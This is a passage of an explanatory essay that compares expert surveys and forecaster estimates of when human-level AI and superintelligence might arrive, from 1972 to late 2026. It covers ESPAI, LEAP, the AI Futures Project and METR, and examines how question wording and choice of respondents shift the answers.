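In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take for a computer to have the intelligence of an adult human. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Hardly anyone chose less than 20. The rest split roughly evenly between 20, 50 and more than 50, so the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

Comparable polls then seem to have stopped for decades. Grace and colleagues list earlier expert surveys starting in 2009, when Seth Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI. One milestone they asked about was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of passing by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding (or $1 billion, on forms with a typing error), respondents moved their dates by only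 a few years.

Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses: 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 from two AGI conferences in Oxford, 26 from the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 29 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. The AGI conference group also gave 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers, so it pulled the combined date towards its own. The most-cited authors' date of 2050 is probably a better guide to the view of established AI scientists, though 71 of those 100 didn't reply.

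The first ESPAI, in 2016, had 352 respondents, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Two years later, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 165 people at three AI conferences when machines would be able to do different shares of the tasks people are paid for. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that they could do 99% within 50 years.

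In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 296 researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. The survey defined this as machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is an easier threshold to meet than the ESPAI's "every task". Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI, and found that their views were similar to those of newly recruited researchers.

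| Asked | Who answered | Threshold | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists (Michie) | Intelligence of an adult human | – | 2022 (middle answer) | – |
| 2009 | 21 at an AGI conference (Baum) | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2012–13 | 170 in all (Müller and Bostrom) | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| | 43 at a philosophy of AI conference | Same | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
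| | 72 at AGI conferences | Same | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| | 26 Greek AI researchers | Same | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| | 29 of the most-cited AI authors | Same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2016 | 352 conference authors (ESPAI) | Every task, more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| 2018 | 165 at AI conferences (Gruetzemacher) | 90% of paid tasks | – | 2043 | – |
| 2019 | 296 researchers (Zhang) | Over 90% of paid tasks | – | 2060 | – |
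| 2022 | 738 conference authors (ESPAI) | Every task, more cheaply | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors (ESPAI) | Every task, more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 | After 2110 |

(In the ESPAI rows the count is of everyone who took part, and fewer people answered the HLMI question. The last 90% date follows from the 80% date of 2110.)

The dates from the 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys are close together. The 50% date was 2060 in both 2019 and 2022, which shows no response to OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-3 in 2020, although Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeated surveys can capture how experts respond to such events.

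### The thirteen-year jump

The 2022 ESPAI closed on 3 August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving had moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues tested the change using the respondents who had given dates rather than probabilities, and found that chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 10,000 tries.

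Chatbots are the obvious explanation, but they weren't the only development in that period. Two widely signed open letters warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and governments began to discuss regulating it. The survey doesn't show whether researchers changed their forecasts only because they had seen better evidence, or partly because expecting human-level AI soon had become respectable.

The jump looks stranger next to the answers to narrower questions. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics competition. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing a task moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. So respondents expected machines to do everything much sooner than before but, on average, expected them to do the specific tasks only slightly sooner.

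The task forecasts moved less partly because most of the tasks were already expected in less than ten years, whereas HLMI was expected in 37. But the change in HLMI was also larger in proportion. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24, and the much longer wait for FAOL also fell by about a third. Respondents may have shortened their timelines in general rather than worked out a new date from the tasks. That would be natural, since nobody can list every task that HLMI has to cover.

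Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in the 2023 survey, even though the forecast for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier.

The survey also contains a less direct forecast, based on respondents' estimates of how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Suppose someone has worked on machine translation for ten years and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance in that time. At the same pace, the rest will take another 20 years. The median projection was 19 years, or about 2042. This assumes steady progress, but 60% of the 2023 respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their career, and only 17% said the first half. Allowing for this would bring the date closer. But reaching human level in one area requires much less than HLMI, so this date needn't match the forecast for HLMI.

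AI Impacts ran the ESPAI again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as forthcoming. The survey's published forecasts are therefore based on answers that are now three years old.

### LEAP's experts in spring 2026

The best recent evidence on broader expert opinion comes from LEAP, a panel of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, who answer a new questionnaire each month. It is broader than the ESPAI, whose respondents all publish AI research. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP because little work had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI's future, or why.

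LEAP asked about AGI, which it defines in terms of non-physical work only, in its eighth questionnaire, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2050 and a conditional probability of 25% by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Allowing for the 80%, the overall chance is roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. By this estimate, LEAP's experts expect AGI somewhat later than the ESPAI's 2023 respondents expected HLMI, even though LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet because it doesn't require physical work such as wiring a house. This doesn't show that researchers have grown more sceptical since 2023, because the two groups are made up of different people, and an economist may have quite different expectations from someone who trains neural networks.

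Another question in the same round suggests that AI was already progressing faster than the panel expected. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. When the round opened, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that was already within the range of the expert and superforecaster medians. Models had made about five-sixths of the progress the median expert expected by December before the questionnaire closed.

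The 2050 forecast could still be right. The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, so they thought AI could do a full day's programming and still be two decades from AGI. But they underestimated how much AI would improve in the eight months after the forecast, so they may also have underestimated its progress over ten years.

### The specialists

In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked attendees of the upcoming Summit on Existential Security by what year they thought AGI would be 50% likely. The 59 people who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 2033 and a mean of 2034.

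The mean and median are unusually close. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean was 41 years later than the median. In this group of 59, a single answer of 2100 instead of 2033 would raise the mean by about a year, so hardly anyone can have given a date that late. The likely reason, according to a commenter on this survey, is that people who think AGI is very far off have less motive to become AI safety leaders, and people who worry about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't come to such a summit.

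The best-known specialist forecasters are the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027 and becomes superintelligent the same year. At the end of 2025 they moved their dates later. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. (He added that the group's forecasts had been later than 2027 even when they published it.)

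The forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

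Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ a team of the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

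A superhuman AI researcher might still be a poor lawyer, so it isn't human-level AI as the surveys define it. The group's other milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is closer to that definition. It would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The group gave a 35–65% chance that it would arrive before 2028.

Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

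### What changed in November

The biggest reason for the revision was METR's 5 November report on Anthropic. As Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded from scores on well-specified tests that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the work.

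Lifland and colleagues used this to estimate a date. They took METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In proportional terms, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, so they use 1.7 for AI's own contribution. One of their simplest extrapolations continues the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line until AI passes the best humans. This gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Another continues the growth in the speedup that employees report from AI, and gives mid-2028.

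The most elaborate method uses their own simulation of AI progress. The simulation has many uncertain settings, so each run produces a different future. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the appearance of a superhuman researcher was February 2027. They then also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, which ruled out many of the fastest runs and moved the median later.

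This method depends on unlikely simulation runs. Before the METR report, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If the world has taken an unusual path that the model allows for, keeping the matching runs makes sense. But if the model is wrong, there is no reason to trust a forecast based on those runs. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the problem, list possible explanations for their error, and say that they couldn't reach strong conclusions. The straight-line methods don't have this problem, and they still mostly point to 2027.

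The methods aren't fully independent, because much of the evidence comes from METR's report or from data about Anthropic's own work. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3. At the low end, AI's share of the acceleration is a factor of 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, which is no more than the forecasters assumed for May. At the high end it is about 2.4. Outsiders can't check where in that range the true figure lies, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted material could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much", and adds that METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, also wants far more concrete evidence.

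Ramez Naam raises a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that forecasters rely on benchmarks whose tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. Data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI suggest that it can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could do with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

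This point is central because METR's estimate of a doubling is also about well-specified tests. It doesn't refute the estimate, though. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released anything as detailed, so he and METR are mostly looking at different companies. AI that is bad at long, messy projects could also speed up research a good deal if people handled those projects and gave it the well-defined parts. But such an AI probably couldn't replace the researchers altogether, as the AI Futures Project expects AI to do in 2027.

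### Why the 2026 forecasts are so far apart

| Asked or published in 2026 | Who | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 59 AI safety leaders | AGI | 50% by 2033 |
| April–May | LEAP experts | AGI, LEAP's definition | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |
| April–May | LEAP superforecasters | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| August | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
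| November | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November | AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The forecasts already differed before METR's report came out, so the report doesn't explain the gap. The AI safety leaders said 2033 two months before LEAP's experts said 2050, and Kokotajlo's August forecast, which also came before the report, was far earlier than anything in LEAP's results. LEAP's experts answered in the spring, without having seen the report, and may well give earlier dates next time.

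Differences in definition don't explain much of the gap either. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that beats the top experts at virtually all tasks sooner than LEAP's panel expects one that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of them, even though the first is harder to build. LEAP's question also requires that the system be on sale at a reasonable price and that most of the panel agree it qualifies. These requirements might add a few years, especially if the experts argue over whether a system qualifies, as Kurzweil predicted at Asilomar, but hardly two decades.

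The commenter's point about who becomes an AI safety leader must explain some of the difference. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to devote their careers to it, and then spend a lot of time with others who agree. Mother Jones describes the groups that worry about catastrophic AI as a small world with many premises that outsiders still dispute. When several of its members revise their dates within the same two weeks after reading the same report, their revisions are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

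Selection can also work in the other direction, because specialists know things that a busy economist doesn't. A panelist who last looked closely at AI in 2024 might not have heard of the spring 2026 models, which someone who follows AI every day would have known about within hours.

Some people who aren't AI safety specialists also expect human-level AI soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2026, found that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Because the respondents aren't AI researchers, their forecasts are little evidence about the technology, but they make it harder to attribute short forecasts to the peculiarities of one small community.

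The deeper disagreement is probably about how much AI will speed up AI research. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so a modest lead today becomes a very large one within a year or two. Someone who leaves out this feedback, or expects some obstacle to cancel it, will get a date decades later from the same facts. Panelists answering LEAP's question don't have to say which they assume.

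### Is it always twenty years away?

AI researchers' forecasts of the wait for human-level AI have shortened, contrary to the old joke that it is always twenty years away. The best evidence is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which researchers answered the same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years. Those in 2022 expected it in 2060, 38 years away, and those in 2023 expected it in 2047, 24 years away.

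Choosing surveys selectively can still make the joke look accurate. The wait was about 28 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 25 in Gruetzemacher and colleagues', and 24 in both the 2023 ESPAI and LEAP's survey of experts. These four surveys span more than thirteen years, and the wait is roughly 25 years in each. But they used different thresholds, LEAP's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the selection omits the waits of 45 and 41 years from 2016 and 2019.

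A constant wait also wouldn't prove that anybody was being foolish. Suppose a researcher thinks the breakthrough is equally likely to come in any year, with a 50% chance within 40 years. Ten years pass and nothing happens. The chance that it takes at least another 40 years is now

2^(−50/40) / 2^(−10/40) = 1/2

so the researcher should still say 40 years, and should keep saying it for as long as nothing happens. Radioactive atoms behave like this, and nobody makes jokes about them. The joke works only against people who claim to see steady progress towards a goal, since they ought to find the wait getting shorter.

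If a forecaster learns only that human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, their 50% date should move later, though by less than the time that has passed unless the yearly chance of arrival is constant or falling. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2025, so perhaps 6% of their probability fell before the 2022 survey. Removing that 6% moves their 50% date from 2061 to the year they had originally given a 53% chance, probably a few years later. The 2022 respondents said 2060. So although the forecast barely changed between the surveys, researchers had apparently seen just enough encouraging progress to offset the passing years, unless the newer respondents differed from the older ones.

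But a forecaster who expects next year's forecast to be five years earlier should move the current one now. Many of the revisions in November 2026 seemed to Mowshowitz to be late reactions to news that people should have taken into account months before. Kokotajlo has revised his dates in both directions, once later, in December 2025, and three times earlier, in 2026, but four revisions are too few to show whether he overreacts.

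## What do surveys find about superintelligence itself?

The dates in the last section are for human-level AI. Few surveys have asked about superintelligence, and the main ones asked how soon after human-level AI it would arrive, not in what year. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of becoming vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty.

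Michie's 1972 poll included a related question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of respondents called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

### The gap after human-level AI

The table gives the median chance of superintelligence, supposing that HLMI already exists.

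| Who answered | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | 10% | 75% |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI researchers | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The 75% figure largely reflects the answers of people from the AGI conferences, the largest of the four groups. The most-cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years at about 50%, close to the result of the much larger ESPAI.

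Respondents also disagreed more than the medians show. For the thirty-year question, the mean answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 62%, with a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard deviation would have been 50 points if half the respondents had said 0% and the other half 100%. For the two-year question, the mean was 19%, nearly double the median, so a minority must have thought a very fast jump quite likely.

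The ESPAI's threshold covers all professions, whereas Müller and Bostrom's covers most, but machines could meet the ESPAI's on cost alone. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full question, which explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Machines that did every job only as well as people, but at a thousandth of the cost, would therefore count. They would transform the economy, but they wouldn't be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, so the 60% may overstate how many researchers expect superintelligence.

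### Why the dates can't simply be added

The ESPAI's figures show why adding a typical gap to the 50% year for HLMI doesn't give the 50% year for superintelligence.

A smooth curve that passes through 10% at two years and 60% at thirty is

chance of superintelligence within t years of HLMI = 1 − e^(−0.06 t^0.8)

This reaches 50% after about 21 years. Adding 21 to 2047 gives 2068.

But the survey's averaged forecast puts the chance that HLMI will exist by 2047 at only 50%. To allow for this, we can split the forecast into five equally likely cases, using the years when the averaged curve reaches 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The 10% and 50% years are published, the 30% and 70% years (2035 and 2080) are rough interpolations, and the 90% year is some time after 2110.

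| HLMI arrives | Superintelligence by 2068 | Superintelligence by 2088 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 69% | 80% |
| 2035 | 63% | 76% |
| 2047 | 50% | 69% |
| 2080 | 0% | 27% |
| After 2110 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 36% | 50% |

So the chance of superintelligence by 2068 is about 36%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2088. The 2068 figure is below 50% because early arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) raises the chance less than late arrival lowers it. If HLMI arrives in 2027 instead of 2047, the chance of superintelligence by 2068 rises from 50% to 69%. If HLMI arrives in 2080, the chance falls to zero.

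Nobody in the survey forecast 2088. The figure assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, but people who expect HLMI soon may also expect a short gap. It also assumes that superintelligence won't arrive before machines can do every physical job, though it could. A better method would combine each respondent's answers about HLMI and the gap, then average the results.

### Would progress explode?

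The ESPAI also asked how likely it was that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example by a factor of ten. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years.

These figures are higher than those for superintelligence, which makes sense if progress can speed up without it. Millions of cheap machines that are only as good as human researchers might be enough to speed it up.

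A third question asked how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion, with progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years, was broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance (41-60%)", the middle of five options. Grace and colleagues point out that most respondents thought it at least about as likely as not. With the median in the middle option, it is equally true that at least half thought it no better than about even. (One of their charts also has its percentages the wrong way round, with "quite likely" labelled 0–20%.)

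The answers are only loosely consistent. A curve through 20% at two years and 80% at thirty years gives about a 35% chance of a tenfold speed-up within five years, somewhat below "about even". But the questions differ, since only the third supposes that AI is already doing nearly all the research. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion overall but took the possibility seriously.

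All of those answers are from 2023 or earlier. METR (2025) describes a later pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. A model trained with twice the computing power and with algorithms that need half as much for the same result has four times the effective compute.

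The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. They thought the speed-up more likely than not only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then. There were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different. Still, the results suggest that people who accept that AI will be good at research can doubt that it will cause explosive progress.

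*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found similar views in interviews with 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven of the 25 brought up limits on computing power, and five brought up data. Many also expected AI to find it harder to come up with good research ideas than to carry them out. One company researcher objected to talk of self-improvement as something that will suddenly start working one day, because it already seemed to be happening gradually.

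Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies. A doctoral student's explanation was that academics who raise such ideas risk looking like crackpots. Some sceptics replied that the companies have investors to impress. The two out of 25 can't be read as a share of the whole field, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

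*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), published after those interviews, argues that an explosion driven by software alone is possible. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Eric Horvitz, and Horvitz had set up the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009.

Their argument depends on a number called r, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but new discoveries get harder to find. If r is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range once AI did all AI research, and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

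That is well within the five years in the ESPAI's question, but the question was about technology in general. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They also say the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration. The group is self-selected and some of its members work for AI companies, so their argument doesn't show how many researchers agree.

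### Recent surveys that come closer to a date

One survey asked about the path to superintelligence, but its respondents were national security professionals rather than AI researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 of them, including officials, military officers and technical experts, as part of a project with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the San Juan and Asilomar conferences. Most of them expected superintelligence soon after AGI, but the institute's phrase for the gap, "following closely behind", could mean months or several years.

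A Swedish survey of the public, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), asked more directly whether AI would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". Those who said yes then chose a period, from less than a year to more than twenty years. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 but thinks people will control it has to answer no, so the answers don't show how many people expect superintelligence.

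LEAP's experts have addressed superintelligence indirectly. In spring 2026 they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and events comparable to the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave level 10 an 11% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. A superintelligence that had existed for some years would presumably reach level 10, though one built in 2039 might not have had time to change much.

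An earlier round, in late 2025, was designed to collect forecasts about AI improving itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* lists questions on programming tests, hiring and company values. One asked when three companies with no more than five full-time employees each would be worth at least $10 billion apiece. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Such companies would be a striking sign of automation, but they could emerge without an intelligence explosion.

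### Who says "never"?

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Only two respondents (1.2%) answered "never" for 10%, compared with 4.1% for 50% and 16.5% for 90%.

Ticking "never" for 90% means only that the person's confidence will never get that high, so someone who thought HLMI 85% likely would have ticked it too. Only the two people who ticked it for 10% come close to saying that HLMI is impossible. Respondents also had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answers should not reflect fears of nuclear war.

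About 30 people, or 17.8%, ticked a box saying that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI. This is hard to reconcile with the other answers, because anyone who believed it should have answered "never" throughout. Perhaps some of them meant that no single method would be enough.

A poll at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI found far more doubt. Asked how soon machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 of 123 people (41%) said never and another 50 said more than fifty years. The conference drew many prominent AI researchers, as well as graduate students. But "every other aspect" could include a sense of humour or even consciousness, while Müller and Bostrom asked only about doing most jobs. Fewer said never when the 2006 poll asked about understanding the brain well enough to simulate human thought (21% on one question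 and 14% on another).

All these "never" answers are about human-level AI. The surveys that asked about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence had no "never" option, so a respondent who thought superintelligence impossible could only enter 0%. We don't know exactly how many respondents rejected superintelligence in particular, because a low probability of it arriving within thirty years could also come from someone who expected it to take fifty.

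Some people objected to the questions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. He thought any talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's past failures.

Others took part but complained in comments collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Tom Ziemke wrote that most of the questions made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible. He asked how anyone could interpret the answers of non-believers who had to assume it would exist. Mark Bishop thought machines might match people in some narrow professions, but he couldn't seriously imagine an algorithm with the broader understanding needed for most professions at once. He said this forced him to answer "never" for HLMI and zero for superintelligence.

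Some of the critics weren't sceptical about AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, objected that the questions compared machines with people who had no machines to help them. Rolf Pfeifer said that the professions will have changed completely by the time anything like HLMI exists. Pei Wang believed that AGI was achievable, but expected its experiences to differ so much from ours that it would solve different problems. On that view, AGI need never surpass people at most professions, so someone quite confident that AGI is on its way could still give a low answer to the question about superintelligence.

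## How much do the wording and the choice of respondents change the answer?

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents asked about all human tasks gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans by 2047, while those asked about all human occupations gave the same chance by 2116. Software assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap must come from the questions rather than the respondents. Few differences between groups of researchers are nearly as large, although people who work on AI safety give far earlier dates than a broad panel of experts.

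### Tasks and occupations

This result is inconsistent with the survey's definitions, taken literally. But the gap appeared in more than one round. The date for occupations was more than 70 years later than the date for tasks in 2016, and 104 years later in 2022.

The statistical processing doesn't explain the gap either. Adamczewski still found a large gap after changing both the curves and the method of averaging them, and it is clearly visible in the raw answers from 2023. Grace (2017) published the equivalent medians for 2016 in *Some survey results!*.

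| Median answer | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance, 2016 | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 50% chance, 2023 | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years, 2016 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 20 years, 2023 | 30% | 2% |

In 2016, then, the median chance within twenty years was a thousand times higher for tasks than for occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They suggest several explanations but haven't tested any of them.

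One difference between the questions is that only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Those asked about FAOL could allow for wars and other disasters. This difference can't explain much by itself. If the two events are really the same, a drop from 30% to 2% means that the respondent sees about a 93% chance of a disruption bad enough to stop the event from happening within twenty years, which hardly any researcher can believe.

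The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that too. The most popular answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. The HLMI group wasn't asked to name the hardest task. Someone who has just said that the hardest job they can think of won't be automated until 2150 can't consistently say that machines will do all jobs by 2050.

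Respondents may also think of the two events as different. "Task" perhaps suggests something short and well defined, like translating a page, and "occupation" years of experience and dealing with awkward customers. If so, respondents to the HLMI question may have pictured something easier than its definition requires.

Researchers could easily test the effect of the order by giving some people the FAOL question without the list of occupations. Until they do, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the lead-in and how much from the words "task" and "occupation".

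### Naming a year or naming a probability

The ESPAI also asks half its respondents for the year in which HLMI will reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers put the 50% date at 2040, and the second group's put it at 2057.

The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, and Grace saw it earlier in trials on people hired through the website Mechanical Turk, so it isn't peculiar to AI researchers. It also affects questions about single jobs. Adamczewski reports that when people estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when people named the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier.

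Whether respondents gave years or probabilities matters when comparing surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked all their respondents for years, and got a median of 2040. The equivalent figure from the 2023 ESPAI is 2043, because the median answer among those who gave years was 20 years. The survey's 2047 figure also includes the people who gave probabilities. For 2016, the equivalent is about 2057. The surveys' definitions still differ, and Grace says the ESPAI's organisers changed theirs partly because they feared people had taken the older one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

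Comparisons between rounds of the ESPAI are safer because each round uses the same mixture of wordings. Even the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years expected by the 2022 respondents as a whole. The change between those rounds was therefore real, but it was 13 years, less than the 17-year difference between the two wordings.

A third approach is to ask about past progress. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own specialities had come towards human level in the past twenty years. About half answered between 5% and 10% of the way, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). At that pace, reaching human level would take at least 200 years in total. The ESPAI's version of the question produced a median of only 19 years in 2023, so Hanson's result may have had more to do with his few respondents,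 or with how slowly AI was moving at the time, than with the question itself.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In its first round, LEAP described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

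The LEAP survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of the vote isn't a probability. For example, a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

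Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 25% chance. If it happens, the panelist expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. (These figures are invented.) The average share to expect is

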